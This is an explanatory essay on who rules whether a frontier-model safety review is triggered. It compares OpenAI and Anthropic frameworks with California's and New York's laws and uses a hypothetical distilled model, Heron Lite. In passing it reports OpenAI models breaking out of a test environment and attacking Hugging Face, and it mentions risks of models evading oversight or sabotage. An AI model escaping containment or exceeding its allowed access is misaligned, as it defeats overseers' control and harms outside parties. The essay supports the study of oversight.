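# Who decides whether an AI safety review is triggered at all

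## What a review trigger is and how a review can fail to start

A review trigger is the condition that makes a safety review of an AI model compulsory. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, write these conditions into their safety frameworks. These are published documents that state which dangers the company tests for, how much capability it considers dangerous, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. The condition may be an amount of computing power used in training, a level of skill at something like breaking into computer networks, or the model's upcoming release to the public. Somebody then has to decide whether the condition currently holds for a particular model. This decision, called the trigger ruling, comes before any judgement about safety, and if the answer is no, a judgement about safety may never follow.

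### Where a review sits on a model's path

Training begins with a long run in which software adjusts a model's billions of numerical weights until it predicts text well. In a second phase, much of it reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Throughout, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that they can test or use. A company usually gives a promising checkpoint first to its own staff, who may write code or run experiments with it (internal deployment), and later to customers (external deployment). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses the same stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment.

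A review gate is a review that a model must pass before it goes further, and it traditionally comes just before external deployment. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical design. Staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that advises the company's leadership. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the SAG assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, and the leadership makes the final decision.

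In 2026 companies began to put safety gates earlier in the development process. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that structured safety documentation should come before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on a review before internal deployment. Each added gate needs its own trigger, so someone has to decide more often whether a trigger has been met.

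A review that does start can stop a release. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that in September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI was deciding whether the model was safe enough. Whether a review is required at all is a separate decision, which people base on the wording of a rule, a description of the model, and an opinion about how the rule applies to the model. They may not use test results, since often nobody has run the tests yet. A company can therefore have very demanding safety standards and still release a model that nobody has measured against them.

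### One release and five ways past the gate

Suppose a company has put a model, Heron, through a full review and found it safe to sell. Eight months later, its engineers have made Heron Lite by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, and have given it extra training on programming. It costs a third as much to run and answers three times as fast. It does about as well as Heron on general tests and somewhat better on programming. Nobody has tested it for dangerous capabilities. The product team wants to launch in nine days, but a full review takes five weeks. Somebody asks whether Heron Lite needs one.

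One possible answer is that the rule does not cover Heron Lite, because it applies to "frontier models" and Heron Lite, being smaller than Heron, is not at the frontier. Real frameworks contain similar exemptions. OpenAI's framework sets a "High" threshold, the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. A footnote covers models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes (trains further on a narrower set of examples) or quantizes (stores at lower numerical precision) from a model it has already found to be below that threshold. These "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This is a sensible default, because a compressed copy is usually a little weaker than the original. But the best reason to believe that capability has risen would be a test result, and the exemption removes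 the occasion for the test. Heron Lite's programming scores are a hint of such a rise, if the person making the ruling has seen them and interprets them that way.

The company might instead accept that the rule covers Heron Lite but classify it as a minor update. That classification depends heavily on which earlier version the company uses for comparison. If six successive updates each raise some capability by 4 percent, each looks minor next to the version before it, but the sixth is about 27 percent above the version that the reviewers examined. Price and speed complicate the comparison further because they can affect safety as well as commercial appeal. An attacker who pays a third as much per attempt can make three times as many attempts on the same budget.

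A third way out is to decide that Heron Lite is not really having a release. It goes to twenty thousand customers as a "research preview", or to every engineer in the company and nobody outside. Internal use is the harder case, because the written rules do treat it differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" those it uses internally, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) brought internal models into the company's risk reports "when we determine" that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. It set one minimum, which was that models deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research always counted. (Anthropic has amended the policy several times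 since; Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since July, as the current one.)

The argument for exempting internal use has weakened. The exemption once looked fairly harmless because few people were in a position to misuse the model, but a model can cause harm without a customer's involvement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

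The company may also read a condition in the rule narrowly. Suppose a rule requires a review when a model "reaches" the threshold for cyber capability, and an engineer has run one quick test three times, with two scores just under the threshold and one just over. A lawyer can take "reaches" to mean that the model gets there reliably, in which case no review is due. A company can also choose the more cautious reading. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence about Astra, a model still in development, and could not rule out that it had "Critical" capability, the highest level in the company's framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI treated that as enough to act on. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the finding led to extra monitoring of all use of Astra with tools, whereas the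 earlier requirement had applied only to training and evaluations. If the rule had required proof that the model had crossed the threshold, the same evidence would not yet have triggered any response.

Finally, someone may report a ruling that was never made. For example, the product manager tells the launch meeting that the legal department has cleared Heron Lite. Perhaps a lawyer said in the corridor that it sounded like an update and asked for details, which never came, or perhaps no lawyer said anything and the manager is lying. The others in the meeting can't tell either case from a real clearance. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, has testified to an episode of this type, apparently concerning the model GPT-4 Turbo, according to the news report *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Whether a lawyer gave an opinion is a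 matter of fact, so it is easier to settle than what "substantial" means. One message to the lawyer would be enough, provided somebody thinks of sending it.

### Why a wrong exemption is hard to find

When reviewers wrongly approve a model, there is a record of the review. OpenAI has committed to documenting the relevant reports made to the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. If harm follows, an investigator can reread the tests and look for the mistake. When a model is exempted from review, as Heron Lite was, the only record might be a line in a chat thread, and the reviewers don't object because they have never heard of the case.

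Under OpenAI's framework, the SAG makes the final decision when it is ambiguous whether the framework covers a model. This helps when somebody recognises the ambiguity and refers the case to the SAG. A product manager who thinks Heron Lite is obviously an update has no reason to do so, and the more confident the manager is, the less likely they are to raise the question with anyone who could correct the mistake.

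Experience also does little to correct wrong decisions to skip a review. Most models that skip one will do no serious harm, including most of those that should have been reviewed, so a series of launches without serious harm doesn't show whether the decisions were right or lucky. Outsiders may notice when a publicly released model has no system card, the report of safety tests that a developer publishes with a model, but they would not know that an internally deployed model exists.

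A missed deadline is easier to detect than a wrong judgment that a change was insubstantial. Anthropic's (2026) policy web page still includes an October 2024 review of the company's first year of compliance. Among the lapses it lists is a round of evaluations that finished three days after the three-month interval had ended, which anyone could find by comparing dates. To find out whether a change was insubstantial, someone would have to repeat the comparison, and would first need a reason to doubt the original answer. Version 3.0 of the policy did provide a later check by requiring risk reports to revisit certain decisions to deploy models internally between reports. But it applied only to in-scope models, and most internal models were in scope only if the company had already determined that they were risky enough.

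Wrong exemptions can be detected. A colleague who expected a review may ask what happened to it, and the same version of Anthropic's policy let staff report suspected noncompliance anonymously, with a choice of recipients. But to make such a report, a person has to know both that the model was released and that a review was due.

### Why there has to be a filter

No company could review every change, although doing so would solve the problem. Developers change their models all the time, and many of these changes are bug fixes, filter adjustments or new price tiers. If Heron's maker ships two hundred changes a year and a full review takes one team five weeks, it would need about twenty teams working year-round. Qualified reviewers are scarce. The more thorough tests that OpenAI describes include expert attempts to make the model misbehave and studies in biological laboratories, which nobody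 would commission for a bug fix.

Too many reviews can also make each one worse. After its evaluations ran late, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The reason is sound, because hurried testers are likely to underestimate what a model can do, although a company that has missed a deadline has an obvious interest in a longer one. Delay can also reduce safety, because some updates repair dangerous behaviour and a rule that held up every change for five weeks would hold up those repairs too.

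A ruling that a model is over a threshold can also lead to burdensome safeguards. OpenAI reported that its stricter security for research had caused "great cost and delays", that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. These burdens come more from safeguards than from review, but they are part of what a manager has in mind when asking whether a model is over a threshold.

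A quick screening test can replace some human judgement. The *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations at "appropriate trigger points", such as the release of an updated model, to find out whether more safeguards or a new report are needed. For Heron Lite, a day of automated testing would replace an opinion about its capability with a measurement. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run such evaluations, so somebody still has to decide when. Somebody also has to decide whether a preview for twenty thousand people counts as a release, because no test of the model can show that.

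### Who makes the ruling and what delay costs them

Safety staff know most about what a model can do. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and told Constantin that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Constantin worried that no single team saw the whole picture any longer. If that is right, it matters for deciding whether to start a review, because a model can look unremarkable to each specialist separately. Delay does little direct harm to safety staff, and they can expect some of the blame if a model does harm. But they depend on the goodwill of the people they hold up, and if they demand a full review of every change, colleagues may stop consulting them.

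Executives know which customers are waiting for the launch, what rivals are about to do, and how much money is at stake. They can also decide whether to launch. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions on deployment, and the same leadership appoints the SAG's members and can decide without the SAG's participation. With a five-week delay, a chief executive loses revenue and perhaps a lead over a competitor, and those losses are certain and soon. The gain from a review is a smaller chance of a disaster that will probably not happen and whose victims would mostly be people outside the company, and even an honest executive can weigh that gain against the losses badly without noticing.

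The general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) and the lawyers under them know how definitions and exceptions work, what the company decided in earlier cases, and how a regulator would probably read a given sentence. This knowledge has become more important as frameworks have turned into legal documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's compliance document under Californian law, and the company's legal department oversees updates to it and helps determine which are required. At Anthropic, at least under version 3.0 of its policy, a designated member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than the legal department, made the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy.

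Lawyers depend on others for knowledge of the model. Deciding whether Heron Lite is a "new model" takes more than interpreting the words, and a lawyer has to rely on the description that the engineers or the product team provide. Lawyers also have personal reasons to favor either answer. Saying that a review is due causes immediate trouble with the launch team, while a wrong "no" causes trouble only if someone looks into it later. But lawyers have professional duties and a reputation to protect, and a breach of the law can harm the company far more than a five-week delay, so counsel may well be the most cautious person involved. An in-house lawyer's only client is also their employer, which is the central difficulty in the theory of gatekeepers, the professionals whose approval a company needs and who can prevent wrongdoing by withholding it.

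The board of directors has the least stake in the launch date and can overrule the others. OpenAI's board can reverse a deployment decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can require reports from the leadership. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the board was to receive quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance. Directors are well placed to judge whether a review is needed because they have little reason to care whether Heron Lite ships in nine days or in six weeks. But they meet only occasionally and learn mostly what executives choose to tell them, and a ruling that no review was needed is unlikely to reach their agenda.

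## What company safety frameworks say about who decides

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve frameworks and finds that evaluations typically take place during training, before deployment and after deployment. The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic are detailed enough to also show where someone has to decide whether a particular model is due for evaluation, how much discretion the wording gives that person, and whether a decision not to evaluate is recorded.

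| | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an assessment | A new or updated deployment that might reach a capability threshold | Deployment of a model that meets the legal definitions; a six-monthly decision on updating its report | The calendar (every 3–6 months); a model that Anthropic considers significantly more capable or riskier than those it has analysed |
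| Words that leave room | "plausible chance", "substantial", "unexpectedly significant" | "in some cases", "where appropriate and practicable", "holistic judgment" | "we determine", "significantly", "could pose" |
| Who makes the ruling | The SAG if coverage is ambiguous; otherwise no one named | No one named for coverage | The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy |
| Who can overrule | The board; the leadership can also act without the SAG | As in the Preparedness Framework, plus oversight by OpenAI Ireland's directors for EU purposes | No stated appeal on single rulings |
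| Record of an exemption | Only if the SAG made the ruling | None required | None required for models left out |

### The Preparedness Framework's coverage test

OpenAI applies this framework to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. A Safeguards Report describes a model's protections and how well they work. A deployment can therefore fall outside the framework if someone decides that the model has no plausible chance of reaching the threshold, or that an existing report already addresses the risk.

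The first is hard to maintain for a model near a threshold, because "plausible" is a low bar. If Heron came close to the High level for cyber capability, then Heron Lite, which programs better than Heron and has never had a cyber test, surely has a plausible chance of reaching it. The second is easier, since OpenAI designed the reports for reuse and expects most deployments may need few new safeguards.

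The framework follows its general test with four examples, which are worded more loosely than the test. The first is every "frontier model" that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. The framework gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define the term. The second is any agent, including significant agents that only staff use, that represents a "substantial" increase in the capability frontier. The third is a change in how customers can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it, if the earlier reports are then "no longer reasonably applicable". The fourth is any incremental update or distilled model with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

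That last phrase has the same weakness as the footnote on distilled models, since only testing could show the increase. A literal reader could also argue that an increase the engineers expected doesn't count. OpenAI presumably didn't mean that, and the general test would still cover such a model. But a product manager looking for an exemption would quote the example rather than the general test.

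These triggers don't include computing power or elapsed time. Anyone with the training logs can check the first, and anyone can check the second, but both are poor proxies for danger. OpenAI explains that newer reasoning methods can unlock capabilities with less training than before. That is a fair argument against relying on compute alone, but less clearly one against using a compute trigger alongside the others.

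When coverage is ambiguous, the SAG decides, and its chair "makes any final decisions needed". One person can therefore end up making the ruling. The leadership appoints the chair, and the post is meant to rotate. OpenAI also lets the leadership decide without the SAG, so that the group cannot "filibuster", but it is unclear whether this power extends to coverage. If an executive and the SAG disagreed about whether Heron Lite was covered, each could claim the authority to decide, and only the board could settle the dispute.

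Once a model is covered, staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that OpenAI has set in advance, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for more thorough tests, called a "deep dive". The SAG does not have to find that a model has crossed the capability threshold because it scored above an indicative threshold, or clear a model because it scored below one.

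Someone also has to decide what counts as "large-scale internal deployment", because the framework requires safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before a model with High cyber capability is deployed that way. The framework's description of the risk ties part of it to a second capability, acting for long periods without human direction, but its list of required safeguards does not include that condition. This difference mattered in the later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

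*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, says the new version's attention to misalignment during internal deployment is much better than the old version's. It still concludes that the text "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. The framework also doesn't specify, at an earlier step, how sure anyone must be before deciding that a model is not covered.

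For "major deployments", OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasoning. But if somebody decides that a model isn't covered, there is no Capabilities Report to publish, and if the case never reaches the Safety Advisory Group, the promise to document the group's reasoning doesn't apply either.

### Three qualifiers in the Frontier Governance Framework

When OpenAI (2026) published its second framework on May 28, it wrote that the earlier Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework's scope follows legal definitions, including thresholds of computing power, which the older one does not use. A model can therefore fall under only one of them, so someone who wants to know whether Heron Lite needs a review has to check both.

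The scope clause only partly covers internal use. OpenAI includes internal models only "in some cases", and the framework lists no criteria for choosing them. For the models it includes, the clause covers only the risk of a model evading human control. It would not cover an employee's misuse of an internal model to plan a cyberattack, which would have to come under the Preparedness Framework or go uncovered.

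One defence of this is that the document exists to meet legal duties, and a company has reasons not to promise more than the law requires, because regulators can hold it to every word. The older framework does cover significant internal agents, but only if they substantially advance the frontier, so an internal model that is only as capable as the best public one could fall outside both documents.

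The second qualifier concerns risk tiers, the levels of capability that serve as thresholds in this framework. OpenAI uses them to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". The phrase qualifies the use of tiers and does not excuse the company from assessing a model. There are legitimate reasons for the qualifier. OpenAI has not yet written any tiers for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations. It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and it notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

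A threshold cannot trigger anything where no tier exists. The wording would also cover cases where a tier exists but the team has no time to apply it before a launch, because "practicable" could mean either scientifically possible or possible in the time available. The framework does not assign anyone to decide which meaning applies.

The third qualifier is the "holistic judgment" OpenAI uses to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI considers test results along with all the other evidence, such as evidence of how sound the tests were. Some judgment of this kind is unavoidable, because a rule based on a single score would be easy to apply but often wrong. Tests contain errors, and a model may perform worse in a test than it would for a determined user.

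But OpenAI also writes that it treats any one measurement of a model's capability as a lower bound on what the model can do. If so, doubts about a test should mostly raise the estimate. The clause doesn't require decision-makers to use doubts that way, and they could as easily use them to dismiss a high score as a quirk of the test. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, as it did with Astra. It offers this as an example of its caution, which is weaker than a rule requiring it.

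For its most capable models already on the market, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report that records the risk assessment. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European Union's code of practice, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

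The last of these exemptions depends on a plan to launch a better model. Launches can be delayed, as GPT-6.1 Astra's was, and the clause doesn't cover what happens to the skipped update if the better model doesn't arrive. Someone does at least have to make a ruling because of the schedule, which isn't true under the coverage clauses. OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing the ruling or recording the reason for it.

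The document mostly assigns responsibility to companies rather than people. One OpenAI subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the United States and another, OpenAI Ireland, is responsible in the EU, where its directors oversee systemic risk. The document refers the reader back to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who approves a deployment. The general counsel, the SAG and several senior officers can propose changes to the text, and the legal department runs the process. This gives lawyers a large part in writing the triggers but no formal authority to rule on a particular case, though a manager might naturally ask the department that maintains a rule what the rule means.

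### Anthropic's calendar and the phrase "we determine"

Anthropic also publishes two documents, a voluntary policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. The voluntary policy is more relevant here because its main trigger, for public models, requires no ruling.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all the models it has publicly deployed by a date no more than thirty days before publication. For a model to be included, nobody has to decide that it is new, at the frontier or significantly changed. If Heron Lite were a publicly deployed Anthropic model, it would be in the next report. However, the report may come months after a model's launch, because Anthropic does not tie it to any release.

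The policy has a second trigger for the time between reports, and this one does depend on judgement. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model that "we determine" is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. This is a good comparison because a series of small updates can together trigger an analysis. People could disagree about whether Heron's 27 percent would be "significantly more".

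The rules for internal models are weaker. Anthropic must publish an analysis within thirty days of determining that an internal model could pose risks significantly exceeding those it has already analysed. The deadline doesn't depend on when staff began using the model, so if no one makes the determination, it never starts. Requiring the determination by a fixed date after first use would add little extra work, and someone would at least have to write down an answer.

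The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, oversees its implementation, approves deployment decisions, proposes amendments and receives reports of noncompliance. A director must be among the possible recipients of complaints about the officer, but much of the system still depends on one person. The chief executive and the officer together decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the management.

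Those two bodies must approve the report themselves in one situation, when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. An outside check is sensible here, since a company under competitive pressure will find the argument attractive. But somebody must first decide that the argument played a "major role", and the people in a position to do that are those who draft and approve the report. An executive who preferred to avoid a vote could give the argument a smaller role in the text.

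The trigger for external review is better designed in one respect. An outside organisation must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. A report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges that it meets the definition, so the chief executive cannot decide that it doesn't unless the other three agree. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report and can object. The "highly capable" condition has no such protection, because a model meets it only "if we conclude" that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. However, the trust can request an external review even if Anthropic has not reached that conclusion.

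### How the wider industry scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) is the most thorough source comparing companies. In it, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded supporting passages and reasons for each company's score on each criterion, 780 scores in all.

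The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent. Of the four groups of criteria, risk governance, which covers decision-making, oversight and audit, had the widest gap between the median (20 percent) and the best available practice (75 percent). Closing that gap requires no scientific breakthrough, because a company can write down who decides whether to measure a model's capacity for deception even if it does not know how to measure it.

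Two of the governance items are directly relevant to who decides whether a review is triggered. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and it scored 75 percent. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 percent for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, the people most likely to discover an exemption afterward. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies qualify significant steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

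Amazon's framework is more specific than most about who receives test results. They go to the head of the team that develops the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The team head has an obvious interest in the launch, and legal counsel works for the company that wants it. The mix is reasonable for deciding what to do about a dangerous result. It doesn't settle who decides whether to test at all, because they receive results only after someone has decided to run the tests.

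The scores warrant some caution because the scorers work for SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management, and took their benchmark from earlier work led by one of them, Siméon Campos. They acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective and that they checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A zero for internal audit means that the framework doesn't mention it, but the company may still have auditors. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's second framework, so some of the texts it ranks have been replaced. Its finding about discretionary language is less dated, as the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" shows.

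### Who can change the trigger

A company that dislikes what a trigger requires can interpret the trigger narrowly or rewrite it. Rewriting has the advantage of usually being public.

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework shows how a company can change what triggers a review. OpenAI had previously said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Version 2 dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part, and allowed the release of models with High capability if the safeguards were good enough. It also stopped tracking persuasion, on the ground that its risks did not fit the new definition of severe harm. A model could then become far more persuasive without triggering anything under the framework. Persuasion returned a year later as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework,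 where it still has no tiers.

Under version 2, the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. The chief executive therefore has the final say on both a launch and the rule that determines whether it needs a review, subject to reversal by the board. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also presents material changes to a board committee and to OpenAI Ireland's directors "for oversight", which is less than asking for their approval, and publishes the changes with reasons within thirty days.

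Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but the update was late. When *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the rewrite in August, the company already could not rule out that Astra was Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) added that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in the meantime.

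Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold, the first to do so. The company thus decided against its own short-term interest, even though so much of the wording left room for interpretation. But it was also rewriting the rule while applying it, which is when a company is most tempted to fit the rule to the model.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety framework, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's. The company has used this process often, issuing five versions of the framework between late February and early July 2026.

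The most instructive of these changes concerns version 3.0's threshold for AI that would compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the productivity of researchers or doubling the rate at which AI itself improves. In April, Anthropic chose the second meaning and described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance.

The two meanings can differ widely. The current policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress then means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A footnote says that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this. A model could therefore meet the reading that Anthropic rejected and fall well short of the one it adopted. The company may well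 have meant the harder test all along, but its "clarification" still decided a whole class of future rulings in advance.

Earlier that year, however, Anthropic ruled on February 10, under the previous version of its framework, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to write a detailed case on the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

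When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that one. It published one for Opus 4.6, so it did not rely on the ruling alone. This is probably the best idea in any of these documents, because when a ruling has become too uncertain to trust, the company still does much of the work that a "yes" would have required, and the ruling matters less.

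The rewrite two weeks later lowered the stakes of a threshold ruling in a different way. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to follow those recommendations on its own. A ruling that a model has crossed a threshold therefore constrains Anthropic less, which weakens both the motive to distort the ruling and the protection that an honest ruling provides.

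### From assigned authority to actual practice

A framework is good evidence of who has authority, but poor evidence of how often people use or exceed it. OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to approve a launch against the SAG's advice, but it doesn't allow a product manager to decide alone whether the framework covers an ambiguous case. The company's own accounts of its rulings are better evidence of how often such decisions happen, but there are few of them.

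Anthropic's review of its safety policy's first year, published in October 2024, describes one example. The original policy had named some placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work on its own, and Anthropic's staff replaced them with tests that the company considered better. The policy was ambiguous about whether this change required an amendment, and the staff took the reading under which it did not. The new tests may well have been better, and Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It voluntarily disclosed the decision after acting on it, and then removed the ambiguity. But the review uses "we" throughout, so a reader cannot tell whether the officer in charge or an engineer made the choice.

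Outside checks may eventually supply more of this. Anthropic's current policy provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out within six months and that the chief executive approved it, but would not judge whether an unreported internal model really fell short of "significantly" riskier.

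A company can announce a decision immediately without making clear who made it. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that evaluations from the past few days, together with expert assessments, "have led us to conclude last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Under the framework, the SAG recommends such a conclusion and leadership decides whether to accept it. "Us" could refer to the SAG, leadership, or a few people who conferred that night.

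## What the law says about when a review is due

California and the European Union have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties, and New York will do so in January 2027. None of these laws requires an official to approve a model before its launch, so the company usually still decides first whether a review is due. The laws differ mainly in who sets the criteria for a review and whether anyone outside the company learns of the decision.

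### California lets the developer define "substantially modified"

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses two numerical tests. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such models and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply to large developers.

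The legislature anticipated one way around the compute test, so the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on a base model and 2 × 10²⁵ on later training has therefore made a frontier model. But the statute doesn't settle whether the operations that went into Heron count towards the total for Heron Lite, its distilled copy. If they don't, Heron Lite could fall outside the law, however well it programs.

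For models the law covers, the main trigger is deployment. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk at length (roughly, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident), but not "substantially modified". Each large developer's published framework must describe how the developer determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", so the company both writes and applies the test. A smaller frontier developer must also publish a basic report, but it doesn't need a framework, so it can decide case by case without stating a test.

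There is a reasonable argument for this arrangement. Legislators in 2025 could not know which modifications would matter two years later, and a published test gives outsiders something to hold the company to. California had earlier considered a numerical threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, that bill would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone with the training logs could have applied this threshold, but a developer can add a dangerous skill with far less computing.

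The word "deploy" is also open to interpretation. It means making a model available to a third party, except where the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to describe a "research preview" for twenty thousand customers as an evaluation. That would be hard to justify if the customers were paying, but the company is the first to decide what its primary purpose is, too.

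Even when a report is due, SB 53 doesn't directly require anyone to test the model. The report summarises the assessments the company carried out under its framework, so there will be little to summarise if the framework didn't require any. The framework must cover how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company, and a large developer must then follow what it wrote. This gives legal force to phrases like OpenAI's "where appropriate and practicable", and critics have already accused OpenAI of a breach over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the state has to show that a company broke its own rule, which is harder if the rule is vague. Companies therefore have a reason to loosen the wording at the next revision, although they would have to publish and justify any material change within thirty days.

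Large developers report separately on internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use, so a developer that hasn't made an assessment has nothing to summarise.

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the smallest revenue that makes a developer "large". A five-week delay to a successful product could easily cost more than that. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to what appears to be a later California State Assembly analysis of the same bill. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers.

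From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which is a good criterion. But the annual review does not cover the term "substantially modified", which the law does not define.

### New York adds a regulator that can write rules

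New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed extensive amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) compares it with California's law. The two laws have almost the same compute and revenue tests, and almost the same trigger for a transparency report. As in California, a large developer's framework must contain its own criteria for deciding when a model is substantially modified. The bill's text, which the New York State Senate publishes, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's statute requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

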